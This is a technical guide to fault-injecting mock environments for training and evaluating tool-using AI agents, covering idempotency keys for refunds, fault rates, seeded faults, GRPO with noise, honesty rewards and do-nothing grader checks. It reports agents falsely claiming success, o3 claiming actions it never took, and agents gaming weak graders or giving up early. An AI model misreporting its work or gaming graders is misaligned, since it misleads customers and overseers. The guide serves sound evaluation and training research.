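An idempotency key avoids the wait. The agent or its harness sends the same key with the first attempt and every retry. The service stores the key with its reply, and if the key arrives again, it returns the stored reply without paying again. If the first request is still in progress when the agent retries, whichever request gets through first makes the payment and the other does nothing. When Li changed LIMBO so that every tool that writes data accepted a key, agents used keys in 98% of episodes and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining duplicates, the agent had either sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried.

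How the key is made also matters. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor and colleagues (2026) compute it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the current time period. If a harness recomputes the key for every attempt, a retry in the next period gets a new key and loses its protection. Separate refunds can also end up with the same key. If two cups are broken and the agent correctly sends two $10 refunds within one period, both get the same key and the customer receives only $10. It is safer to create a random key once, when the agent decides on the refund, and store it until the refund is settled.

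When a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, Mansoor and colleagues retry only after reading back the state and checking that the first attempt had no effect. They acknowledge that this leaves a small window for duplicates. If the amount is large, the agent should hand the case to a person.

### Recording whether the state changed

To train or test any of this, the mock needs two timeouts that look identical to the agent, one before the payment and one after it. In simplified form:

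```python
def refund(state, order_id, amount, key=None, fault=None):
    if fault == "timeout_before":
        raise TimeoutError("Request timed out")
    if key is not None and key in state["keys"]:
        reply = state["keys"][key]               # a repeat pays nothing
    else:
        # checks against the shop's records (layers 6 to 8) go here
        state["orders"][order_id]["refunded"] += amount
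        reply = {"refund_id": f"R-{501 + len(state['refunds'])}",
                 "order_id": order_id, "amount": amount, "status": "pending"}
        state["refunds"].append(reply)
        if key is not None:
            state["keys"][key] = reply
    if fault == "timeout_after":
        raise TimeoutError("Request timed out")
    return reply
```

The function looks for the key before it checks how much is left to refund. If it checked the amount first, a repeated full refund would get an error instead of the original reply. A fuller version would also reject a request that reuses a key with a different amount, as Stripe does. To imitate a request still in progress, the mock queues the refund and carries it out when the simulated clock reaches a set time. LIMBO uses a delay of 90 seconds, or a random one between 40 seconds and two hours.

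A fault model needs all of these outcomes. If every timeout happens before the payment, a plain retry always works and training rewards it. If every timeout happens after the payment, the agent learns never to retry, and some customers will get nothing because their payment never went through.

The mock also has to keep a list of the refunds it actually made, because the grader can't tell from the transcript whether a customer got $10 or $20. Agents don't reliably notice duplicates either. In LIMBO, they reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had created one. Li's grader reads only the services' records, and it counts a duplicate even if the agent later reversed it, since the customer was still charged twice.

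A second list should record every injected fault, the call it affected and whether the state changed. ClawEnvKit, the environment generator by Li and colleagues, keeps a list of injected errors that its grader uses to score robustness. The agent should not have access to either list.

Two more faults in LIMBO depend on these records. In one, a request to store a batch of database rows times out after the service has stored half of them, and the agent should send only the missing half. In the other, the network delivers a single request twice. The agent sees an ordinary success and has no reason to check for a duplicate, so only a key sent with the first attempt can prevent one. Leading models created duplicates in 74% of those episodes.

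### Evidence on how often tools fail

The largest published count of tool errors comes from Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, a method for training agents to recover from mistakes. They ran agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool replies, of which 24,510 (13.8%) were errors. A language model then sorted the errors into eight families:

| Family | Share | Likely cause |
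| --- | --- | --- |
| Server or gateway unavailable | 33.6% | Service |
| Login or permission | 17.9% | Either |
| Timeout | 14.7% | Mostly service |
| Missing resource | 10.5% | Mostly agent |
| Invalid arguments | 10.2% | Agent |
| Unspecified execution error | 8.3% | Either |
| Rate limit | 4.5% | Mostly service |
| Network connection | 0.3% | Service |

The causes in the last column are approximate, because Dong and colleagues grouped errors by their wording. An agent can cause a timeout by requesting far too much data, or a rate limit error by calling too often.

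By this rough division, the service caused about 53% of the errors and the agent about 21%, while either could have caused the other 26%. Service faults would then affect between 7% and 11% of all tool replies. The estimate is imprecise, partly because one error could count towards several families.

A strict mock needs to inject only the service's faults, because it already returns an error whenever the agent invents an order number or leaves out a required field. If the mock also answered some valid calls with "invalid argument", the agent would learn to doubt correct calls. Dong and colleagues, however, inject all eight fault families, although only in forms that suit the tool in question.

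They also inject the families equally often, so agents get enough practice with rare ones. Each family makes up about an eighth of the injected faults, which makes network errors about 40 times more common than in their own log. That's sensible for training, but it means neither the mix nor their injection rate of 20% per reply is an estimate of what happens in production.

The 13.8% also comes from benchmarks rather than production. Many of these benchmarks use realistic tools, but agents may make more mistakes on hard benchmark tasks than on routine work.

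Production data is scarce. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses records from more than a thousand customers of its monitoring software. In February 2026, 5% of these customers' calls to language models failed, and 60% of the failures were rate limits. In March, 2% failed, and almost a third of those were rate limits. These figures cover calls to models, not agents' calls to tools, so they are at best a hint about tool failures. Such rates are also unstable, since the share of all calls that hit a rate limit fell from 3% to less than 0.7% in a month.

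A team with an agent in production can set better fault rates by counting each tool's failures in its own logs. Error logs miss silent faults, but the team can estimate those by comparing a sample of successful replies with the service's records. Truncated data belongs in the fault model even if it is rare, because it led to more fabrication than any other fault that Kaynar and colleagues tested.

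### From calls to whole tasks

A rate that sounds low for one call can affect most tasks. If each call fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one fault in n calls is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 5% per call, a task with 20 calls has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one fault.

| Chance of a fault per call | 5 calls | 20 calls | 50 calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
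| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 7% | 30% | 77% | 97% |
| 25% | 76% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

The last row is the default in ClawEnvKit, where Li and colleagues make a quarter of all calls return error 429 or 500. An agent there would almost never complete a 20-call task without hitting an error. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) also uses high rates. Its "mild" and "harsh" sets of faults have probabilities that add up to 12% and 43%, respectively. Even the mild set would affect about nine in ten 20-call tasks.

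High rates can also make a transient fault behave like a persistent one. At a 25% failure rate, a call and its first two retries all fail 1.6% of the time. In a task with 20 separate operations, this happens at least once in 27% of attempts, so an agent that sensibly gives up after three tries would fail those attempts by chance.

It is usually easier to choose what share of tasks should contain a fault, then calculate the rate per call. For half of all 20-call tasks to run without a fault, each call needs about a 3.4% chance of one. Another option is to plan a single fault for each chosen task, as Kraishan and Kaynar et al. both did in their tests. Long tasks then don't collect more faults than short ones, and the builder can make sure that important calls, such as refunds, fail often enough to matter.

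The formula assumes independent faults, but real ones often come in clusters. Suppose a service is down 5% of the time, in outages much longer than a task. About 5% of tasks then hit a fault, rather than 64%, but nearly every call in those tasks fails. An agent can retry after a scattered fault, but in an outage it has to stop and report what it has and hasn't done. A mock can include both situations by adding a few long outages on its simulated clock to the scattered faults.

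### Whether faults destroy repeatability

There is a serious argument for leaving faults out altogether. In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026) trained small models on five mocks of Jira and Confluence, Atlassian's workplace programs for tracking tasks and sharing documents. The mocks contain no randomness, so the same series of calls always gets the same replies. Researchers can therefore trace a reward exactly to the agent's actions and reuse the mocks as a fixed test after changes to the software.

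Random faults would undermine that. If an outage hit three of eight equally careful rollouts, GRPO would discourage good behaviour because of bad luck.

With Vissa and colleagues' approach, one model's average reward for creating Confluence pages rose from 0.35 to 1.00, although they measured this on the same prompts they had used for training. They acknowledge that their mocks leave out rate limits, permission errors, stale reads and partial responses. They propose to cover these separately, with recorded replies, injected faults and a small trial on a live account.

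A mock can have faults and still be repeatable. The builder draws the faults in advance from a seed, a number that fixes a random generator's output, and gives every rollout in a group the same seed. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) used matched fault schedules in this way to compare recovery methods on 100 tasks. Every method met the same faults, so a difference in scores couldn't come from one method having easier faults. The same reasoning applies to eight rollouts of one task.

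An ordinary random generator won't give every rollout the same faults, because rollouts make different calls. If the mock draws one random number per call, an agent that looks up the order twice instead of once shifts every later fault by one call. Scheduling the third call to fail has a similar flaw, since the third call may be a refund in one rollout and a search in another.

LIMBO attaches each fault to a particular kind of call, such as the first refund for a given customer. If the agent's first attempt is invalid, the service returns its normal error and saves the fault for the next matching call. For faults at a given rate, a mock can compute the random number from the call itself:

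```python
import hashlib, json

def draw(seed, tool, target, attempt):
    text = json.dumps([seed, tool, target, attempt])
    digest = hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).digest()
    return int.from_bytes(digest[:8], "big") / 2**64

fails = draw(4117, "refund_order", "A-1001", 1) < 0.05
```

The first refund attempt for order A-1001 now either fails in all eight rollouts or succeeds in all eight, whatever else the agents do. Python's built-in `hash` function won't work because by default it gives different results for text each time the program starts. The `target` should contain only what identifies the operation. If it included a free-text note, an agent could escape a fault by rewording it. When a task recurs later in training, it should get a new seed so that the agent can't memorise which call will fail.

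Rollouts with the same seed can still encounter different numbers of faults if one makes more calls than another. The agent's own choices cause that difference, so letting it affect the reward is reasonable.

### Fault injection with Google's ADK

Builders don't have to write all of this themselves. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, has an experimental feature that intercepts an agent's tool calls and returns prepared replies. ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations* describes its settings: an error code and message or a fixed reply, the arguments that trigger it, a probability, a random seed, and a delay of up to 120 seconds. This example makes 5% of refund calls for one order fail:

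```python
ToolSimulationConfig(
    tool_name="refund_order",
    injection_configs=[
        InjectionConfig(
            match_args={"order_id": "A-1001"},
            injection_probability=0.05,
            random_seed=4117,
            injected_error=InjectedError(
                injected_http_error_code=503,
                error_message="Payment service unavailable.",
            ),
        )
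    ],
)
```

If no injection applies, the simulator can have a language model generate a reply or let the real tool run. A builder can therefore put the simulator in front of an existing mock without changing the mock or the agent. The builder can also use fixed replies to model silent faults, such as a list with half its rows missing.

However, the injected reply replaces the call, so the tool never runs and its records never change. A refund that times out this way has never gone through, so retrying it is always safe. An agent trained only on this simulator would learn to retry without checking, which would pay a customer twice if the first refund had gone through.

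An injector that changes the reply after the tool has run has the opposite weakness. The formula in *Agent-Reflex* does this by replacing the tool's true reply with a failure. Unless the mock undoes the operation, a refund could go through while the agent reads "permission denied", a combination that a real service should never produce. For tools that change records, it is better to build the faults into the mock, as in the `refund` function above, and use a general injector for tools that only read.

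## Training agents with injected faults

Once a mock fails realistically, a team must decide how the agent should learn from the failures. The agent can imitate recorded recoveries or practise on the faulty mock by trial and error. If it practises, the team must also decide how many rollouts to inject with faults, when to make the faults harder, whether every task should stay solvable, and what to reward when a task isn't solvable.

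### Demonstrations of recovery

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate more than 50,000 transcripts in which a tool fails and the agent deals with it. They started from ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use tasks, and inserted seven kinds of failure. Where a call failed, they cut off the transcript and had GPT-5 write the rest, including a sensible recovery. During training, they gave extra weight to the text after each "Recovery:" tag.

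The agent also gets help at run time. When a tool fails, a program finds the most similar of about 55 stored failures and supplies its recovery action. The table shows how often agents recovered from a failure with and without this lookup. In this comparison, CRITIC, a rival method that corrects the agent at run time, had a 70% chance of being able to consult recovery instructions.

| Model | Original | Trained on successes | CRITIC | PALADIN, no lookup | PALADIN |
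| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 76.3% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 81.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 63.4% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 89.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

Training on demonstrations of recovery helped three of the four models much more than training on demonstrations of success. For Llama, recovery demonstrations made no difference without the lookup. CRITIC also outperformed PALADIN on all four models when PALADIN ran without the lookup, so instructions given at the moment of failure helped more than the training did.

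GPT-5 wrote the demonstrations, simulated the tools in the tests and graded the results. The agents may therefore have learned partly what GPT-5 grades as a good recovery, and the high percentages are weak evidence of how they would perform with real services.

### Practice on the agent's own errors

A fixed set of demonstrations goes out of date during training, because the model stops making its old mistakes and starts making new ones. Ordinary GRPO doesn't have this problem, but it has another. It makes a failed call less likely without showing the model what to do after the error. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* describes a way to get practice at exactly that point:

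1. The model attempts a task eight times, and GRPO updates it as usual.
2. A program picks out the attempts with a malformed or wrong tool call.
3. For a malformed call, the program writes a standard error message. For a wrong call, a second language model compares it with the correct one and writes the error that a service might return, without giving away the answer.
4. The model continues several times from the failed call and its error message, and GRPO compares these continuations with each other.

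In ordinary training, an error might occur in only one of eight rollouts, so GRPO never compares two reactions to it. Here every continuation starts from the same error.

On the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 46.75% with this method and 42.75% with ordinary GRPO. Its success rate rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points after an error and by 1.75 without any error. When every error message gave the same general advice to check the call, the model reached only 44.0%, so most of the gain depended on specific messages. Extra computing doesn't explain the gain, because with 432 updates each, ordinary GRPO scored 41.75% and this method 46.75%.

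All of these errors are the agent's own, so the method teaches it to correct bad calls rather than to cope with outages. If the mock can save its state, the same approach would work for injected faults: the trainer would save the state right after a timeout and start eight rollouts from there. This is untested, but it would give the agent far more practice with a lost reply to a refund request than it would get if such faults only came up by chance.

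### How many rollouts to disturb

Chen and colleagues mix disturbed and undisturbed rollouts of the same task. Their method, NoisyAgent, works like this:

1. Training starts without any noise.
2. The model attempts each task 64 times. Once noise begins, it affects some of these rollouts, but never more than half.
3. In the noisy rollouts, another language model alters some tool replies. It can replace them with errors, cut them short, put wrong information in them or pad them with useless detail. It can also make the simulated user vague, inconsistent or long-winded. The user's real goal stays the same.
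4. The trainer calculates advantages separately for the clean and the noisy rollouts.
5. The trainer compares the two success rates. When the noisy rate comes within 5 percentage points of the clean one, it increases both the difficulty of the noise and the share of noisy rollouts.

The fourth step changes what the model learns from a success. Suppose three of a task's four clean rollouts succeed, and one of its four noisy rollouts succeeds.

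| Rollout | Advantage, calculated together | Advantage, calculated separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean success | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Clean failure | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Noisy success | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Noisy failure | −1.00 | −0.58 |

Calculating separately for runs with and without noise makes a success with noise count three times as much as one without it, and a failure with noise count a third as much as one without it. Using the same fault seed for every run in the noisy group would keep luck in which faults occur from affecting the comparison.

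Chen and colleagues tested how the mix affected Qwen3-8B on food delivery tasks from VitaBench, a benchmark of everyday services. The table shows average success rates.

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Some noisy rollouts, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Some noisy rollouts, rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

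Agents trained with noise in every rollout did worse than agents trained without noise, even when the test was noisy. This is a strong reason for caution about adding noise to every rollout, though the result comes from one model and one kind of task.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan trips while each tool call failed at random with a fixed probability. Failure rates of up to 5% had little effect on the final model. At 10%, training became slower and less stable, and the model's success rate fell noticeably.

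The length of the rollouts may explain why a failure rate as low as 10% did damage. The successful examples that Wu and colleagues used to prepare the model averaged 9.2 tool calls. If the later rollouts were about as long, a 5% rate would have put at least one fault in 38% of them, and a 10% rate in 62%. The drop would then have appeared roughly where most rollouts contained a fault, which fits NoisyAgent's limit of one half.

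The wording of the error could also be to blame. The agent received a message that the tool was "not available", but the next call would usually have worked, so an agent that believed the message would stop using a tool it needed. Wu and colleagues tested the finished models only without failures, so their result doesn't show whether the 10% model had become better at handling faults.

A high fault rate isn't always harmful. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) disturbed 40% of the calls in half of their rollouts, with at most five random faults per rollout, and the trained model did as well as before on clean tasks. They calculated the advantages of clean and noisy rollouts together. Neither team compared this with calculating them separately, so keeping half of the rollouts clean has better support than separating the advantages.

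### What NoisyAgent gained

Chen and colleagues compared NoisyAgent with the same training without noise. On noisy versions of τ²-bench's shop tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 31.8% of attempts after noise-free training and 36.4% after NoisyAgent training. On the airline tasks, the rates were 32.5% and 38.0%. For the larger Qwen3-32B, they were 37.7% and 43.2% on the shop tasks, and 39.0% and 46.0% on the airline tasks. Across the two models and six kinds of task, the gains ranged from 1.3 to 7.0 points. Success on clean tasks also rose, by 0.5 to 3.0 points.

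It is hard to tell how much of this came from practice with faulty tools, because the training and the tests also included difficult users. The tests also favoured NoisyAgent, because the noisy benchmark uses much the same kinds of noise as its training and several of NoisyAgent's developers helped to create it.

On noisy shop tasks, Qwen3-8B made an average of 11.4 tool calls after NoisyAgent training, compared with 13.7 after training without noise, so it wasn't checking more. Chen and colleagues examined 23 shop tasks that the original model failed under noise and the NoisyAgent version completed. In 78% of them, the original model had gathered all the information it needed but never made the decisive call. In one task, it had found both orders that a customer wanted to return, but then started recommending desk lamps. The training seems to have taught the agent to stay on task after an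 error, which is useful but doesn't help it notice a truncated list.

Meituan, a Chinese technology company, used the same approach on a much larger model, the 560-billion-parameter LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601. Its training included imperfect users and tools that gradually became more difficult. This raised the model's scores from 62.2 to 67.1 on a noisy version of τ²-bench and from 13.3 to 20.5 on a noisy version of VitaBench. Its scores on the clean versions rose by about one point. The approach therefore isn't limited to small models, but this is hardly independent confirmation, because some of NoisyAgent's developers work at Meituan.

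### Raising the difficulty

In NoisyAgent, raising the difficulty during training added only 1.5 points on the noisy delivery tasks, much less than mixing clean and noisy rollouts did. Its 5-point rule could also move a model to harder noise before it has learned anything. On VitaBench's travel tasks, the untrained Qwen3-8B succeeded in 1.75% of clean attempts, so the gap between clean and noisy rollouts can't exceed 1.75 points, and the rule would increase the noise. A builder who copies the rule should also require a minimum success rate on clean rollouts.

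Bench2Robust makes the faults harder by changing what the agent has to do about them. At first, a retry is enough. Later, some tasks require the agent to switch to another tool, and in the end some are impossible. The training has five phases:

| Phase | Retry / switch / impossible | Most random faults per rollout | Condition for moving on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 / 0 / 0% | 2 | Average reward above 0.25 three times in a row |
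| 2 | 80 / 20 / 0% | 2 | Agent switches in over 25% of cases and passes over 25% |
| 3 | 60 / 40 / 0% | 5 | Same as phase 2 |
| 4 | 40 / 50 / 10% | 5 | Agent hands over more than half of the impossible tasks, keeps rollouts short, and does no worse on the others |
| 5 | 30 / 45 / 25% | 5 | None (last phase) |

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare these phases with a fixed mixture, so the table is a reasonable but unproven starting point.

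Training can also focus on what the agent currently gets wrong. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) uses one language model to find patterns in failed rollouts and another to write new tasks that exercise those weaknesses. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on τ²-bench's retail tasks from 66.4% to 74.9%. The study injected no faults, but its method could easily be applied to them. If an agent handles timeouts well but keeps failing to notice truncated lists, the next batch should contain more truncated lists.

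### Keeping tasks solvable

With purely random faults, an agent that retries blindly looks robust if the fault happens to clear, while one that retries sensibly can fail because the same tool breaks four times in a row. Bench2Robust therefore fixes in advance what a recovery requires. For a refund, its three scenarios could look like this:

| Scenario | What the mock does | What the agent should do |
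| --- | --- | --- |
| Retry | The order lookup sometimes fails but is never blocked | Try again |
| Switch | The order lookup is blocked for the whole rollout, but a list of the customer's orders works | Find the order in the list |
| Impossible | Every tool that could issue the refund is blocked | Tell the customer that there has been no refund, and pass the case on |

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues added five tools to τ²-bench's shop to make switching possible. One finds a product by its name instead of its number, and another returns all of a customer's orders at once. Random faults still occur in all three scenarios, but never more than twice in a row on the same tool, which keeps retry tasks solvable. However, the agent could learn that a tool that fails three times in a row is blocked. Real services have no such limit, and varying the limit between tasks would make this pattern less reliable.

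A more serious simplification, which Chen, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, is that a call that returns an error never takes effect. The same is true in Google's simulator. Anyone who adopts the three scenarios for a payment tool should add cases where the call times out even though the refund went through.

NoisyAgent tries to keep every task solvable by leaving the user's goal unchanged, but that doesn't guarantee it. If a tool returns a wrong price and no other tool contradicts it, the agent has no way to find the right one. A builder can test for this with a scripted agent that follows the reference solution, retries after errors and uses the alternative tools:

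```python
def check_solvable(task, seed):
    env = make_env(task, seed=seed)     # same faults as in training
    scripted_agent(env, task.reference_solution)
    return grade(env, task) == 1
```

If the script passes without using information the agent wouldn't have, the task is solvable. If it fails, the builder should look at the task before labelling it impossible, because there may be a solution the script didn't try.

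### Why notes in the prompt beat training

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 937 shop tasks and tested it on 402 others. They also tried adding recovery notes to the prompt. The notes list how often tasks still succeeded after each kind of error, which tools can replace others, and a few rules, such as retrying a failed tool at least once and never guessing missing data. The model had these notes throughout training.

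| Version | No faults | Faults | Faults, with the five extra tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Training only | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Notes only | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Training and notes | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

When faults were injected, the notes alone added 16.8 points and training alone added 6.3. Neither had a measurable effect on tasks without faults. Using both together also helped at lower fault rates. When 5% of calls had faults, the model with both completed 62.2% of the tasks, compared with 53.2% for the original model.

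Part of the explanation is probably that the original model could already retry a call or switch to another method but didn't do so unprompted. In one task, its first call returned a garbled reply, and it handed the customer to a human without trying another way to find the account. Adding a line to the prompt is enough to change that. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen this behavior after the model recovers by chance. That happened too rarely, so Chen, Nguyen and colleagues put the notes in the training prompt.

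This choice could also have made the trained model perform worse without notes. If the list of replacement tools is always in the prompt, the model has little need to memorize it during training. A fair comparison would need a model trained on the same faults without notes. The study includes an ordinary GRPO run without notes, but it brought no gains under faults or on clean tasks, so it probably didn't teach the model much.

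The notes also had the advantage of reliable feedback that a deployed agent rarely gets. After each test task, the benchmark's result, showing whether the agent had succeeded, went into the statistics for the next one. In a separate comparison on all 1,339 tasks, the model scored 23.2% without notes, 37.8% with fixed notes and 41.6% with notes updated during the test. Most of the gain came from the rules and the list of replacement tools, as statistics alone raised the score to only 24.9%.

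Training was more useful for faults that a rule can't easily catch. The notes raised success by 18 to 25 points after timeouts, rate limits, server errors and garbled replies, which are all obvious errors. When replies contained wrong values, the notes lowered success by 4.6 points, and adding training to the notes then raised it by 10.5 points. This agrees with the earlier finding that instructions to check results do little against silent faults. Each figure covers a single fault type in one training run, so the exact numbers could easily change in another run.

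The larger Qwen3-8B gained less from the notes. It scored 33.3% originally, 37.4% with training, 39.3% with notes and 41.4% with both. Recovery notes are therefore worth trying first, since they take almost no effort to write, before measuring what training adds. Notes do make each task more expensive to run, as the 4-billion-parameter model used about 110,000 tokens per faulty task with them and 70,000 without. They also need adapting to the tools, because a rule like "Retry at least once" could issue a refund twice if the request has no idempotency key.

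### Rewarding an honest failure

In Bench2Robust, an agent gets no reward for correctly recognising that a task is impossible. It can earn partial credit for required actions completed before it got stuck, but it scores the same whether it honestly reports the problem or invents a success. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues left out this reward because they feared it would teach the agent to stop too early, so they don't claim that their model learned when to stop.

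When OpenAI trained GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, it included tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). This was meant to correct problems in earlier models. GPT-5's predecessor o3 sometimes claimed to have done things it hadn't, and earlier models invented information when a tool was unreliable. In some of the tasks, OpenAI disabled tools such as the web browser or made them return error codes. Others were coding jobs with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access, or questions about an image that wasn't there.

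The first three rows of the table give the share of answers that a grader judged deceptive. The last row gives how often the model correctly declined to answer on AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that can't be answered.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (thinking version) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Browsing with broken tools | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Coding tasks | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Questions about a missing image | 0.87 | 0.09 |
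| AbstentionBench (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.53 |

These are large improvements for a leading commercial model, and the first three tests closely resemble the situations it had trained on. The gain on AbstentionBench was much smaller, and GPT-5 still failed to decline nearly half the time. Rewarding honesty about broken tools seems to have helped mainly with broken tools and similar cases. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the reward, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways.

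None of the four measures counts tasks that the model abandoned but could have finished, so a model that gave up at the first error would get a perfect score for browsing with broken tools.

### The risk of early surrender

An agent that has just seen an error often can't tell whether the tool will recover. If the agent gets full reward for admitting that it can't finish an impossible task, it could learn to give up on solvable tasks too. The risk is greatest when the trainer also penalizes extra turns.

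Suppose an agent hits the same error in eight rollouts. In four, it stops immediately and reports the error honestly. In the other four, it retries twice, with a penalty of 0.05 per turn. In one version of the task, the second retry works. In the other version, the tool keeps failing, and the agent then reports the failure in those four rollouts too.

| Version | Reward, stops at once | Reward, retries | Advantage, stops at once | Advantage, retries |
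| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool recovers | 0 | 0.90 | −1 | +1 |
| Tool stays down | 1 | 0.90 | +1 | −1 |

If half of the tasks are impossible, the two effects cancel and the agent learns nothing about retrying. If more than half are, it learns to give up. Removing the turn penalty from the impossible version helps, because all eight rollouts then get a reward of 1 there, every advantage is zero, and only the solvable version influences whether the agent retries. Making the penalty smaller doesn't help, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. To prevent endless retries, the trainer can penalize turns beyond a reasonable number, such as three attempts at the same call.

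The figures in Bench2Robust don't show whether its agent gave up too early. The agent handed 23.7% of cases to a human before Chen, Nguyen and colleagues introduced impossible tasks, and 33.3% in the later phases. Up to a quarter of the later tasks were impossible, so correct handovers could explain the whole increase. As a precaution, the last phase ends early if the agent keeps handing over too many cases.

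A reward scheme that distinguishes honest reporting from both fabrication and giving up could look like this. The numbers are illustrative, and their order within each column matters more than their exact values.

| How the rollout ends | Solvable task | Impossible task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent completes the task | 1 | Can't happen |
| It tries the sensible options, then reports accurately what it did and didn't do | 0.2 | 1 |
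| It reports the failure honestly at the first error | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| It claims a result that it never obtained | 0 | 0 |

The reward of 0.2 for an honest failure on a solvable task is a compromise. If one rollout succeeds and seven fail honestly after a proper attempt, the success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so training still strongly favours finishing the task. If no rollout succeeds, honest reports score above invented ones. But on tasks far beyond the agent's ability, this also rewards the agent for repeatedly saying "I can't", so such tasks should stay rare until it can solve some of them.

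The grader needs the mock's records to apply this scheme. The list of injected faults shows whether the agent had any working way to issue the refund, and the list of refunds shows whether its report was true. After a timeout, "I couldn't issue the refund" is false if the payment went through. The accurate report is that the refund may have gone through and that someone should check before sending it again.

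As with refused permissions, each impossible task needs a solvable counterpart. The two should have the same request and first error, so that the agent can't tell them apart until it has made a reasonable effort. If every impossible task started with "permission denied" and every solvable one with a timeout, the agent could learn to distinguish them by the error message alone.

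## Checking that the environment and the agent are ready

A contract audit examines one tool at a time. Before training starts, a builder also needs to test the tools, the injected faults and the grader together, most easily by running agents that should fail. After training, the builder needs to test the agent on faults it hasn't encountered before.

### Scripted agents that should fail

A scripted agent is a short program that makes fixed tool calls without a language model, so running it on every task costs almost nothing. Several of these scripts for refund tasks follow the reference solution and spoil one thing:

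```python
DONE = "I have refunded your order."

def send(env, tool, args):
    try:
        env.call(tool, args)
    except Exception:
        pass                              # a bad agent ignores errors

def does_nothing(env, task):
    return ""

def claims_success(env, task):
    return DONE                           # without making a single call

def sends_malformed_calls(env, task):
    for tool, args in task.reference_solution:
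        send(env, tool, {**args, "notify": True})
    return DONE

def never_logs_in(env, task):
    for tool, args in task.reference_solution:
        if tool != "log_in":
            send(env, tool, args)
    return DONE

def retries_forever(env, task):
    for tool, args in task.reference_solution:
        send(env, tool, args)
    while not env.finished:               # until the step limit
        send(env, tool, args)             # repeats the last call
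    return DONE
```

All five should fail every task. If one passes, the table shows where to look first.

| Script | Likely cause of a pass |
| --- | --- |
| Does nothing | The grader accepts unchanged records and an empty answer |
| Claims success | The grader believes whatever the agent writes |
| Sends malformed calls | The mock ignores unknown fields |
| Never logs in | The mock doesn't check who is calling |
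| Retries forever | The grader ignores duplicates or the step limit |

If the harness handles login, the fourth script should use an account without permission for refunds.

The last script can pass if the customer is owed a full refund, because the service rejects every repeat request and the final records are correct. In that case, the grader has to fail the script for hitting the step limit.

### When doing nothing beats GPT-4o

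In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers a benchmark's tasks, grading and reporting. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with the tasks in seven, the grading in seven, and the reporting in all ten.

On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that returned nothing passed 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The tasks that the first agent passed were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The correct outcome for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent passes them by doing nothing.

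The problem was smaller in τ-bench's retail domain, where Zhu and colleagues put the share of such tasks at 6%. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) counted 5 of 115 (4%) by running an empty attempt through the official grader. In another 2% of the airline tasks, the grader only checked whether the answer contained a piece of text, so an agent could pass by pasting in the whole database.

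Training on such tasks would reward an agent for ignoring the customer. The grader should also require the agent to tell the customer that the change isn't possible.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) turns this into a general rule that a score can be used as a headline result or a training target only if a do-nothing agent scores lower than a reference agent. The rule came from a project on moving database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. One score measured how closely the new code's output matched the old code's. Much of the old code printed nothing, so an empty program matched its output perfectly. The empty program beat the real agent on every headline score published up to then.

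### Scripts that should do well

A grader that fails every script would also fail the bad ones, so the environment should also be tested with a script that solves the task. In *Anchor* (2026), the known solution passed all 300 tasks in Odoo, a business program, and a run that did nothing passed none. *Anchor* also looked for runs that scored better than the best known solution, which would suggest cheating, and found none.

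In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) used a range of scripts to check a simulated clothing shop that an agent runs for 30 days or more. Scores go from 0 to 1.

| Script | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Does nothing | 0.000 |
| Plays every known exploit | 0.039 |
| Attends every day but never acts | 0.100 |
| Ships everything and decides nothing | 0.463 |
| Follows a checklist | 0.638 |
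| Sets priorities with simple rules | 0.764 |

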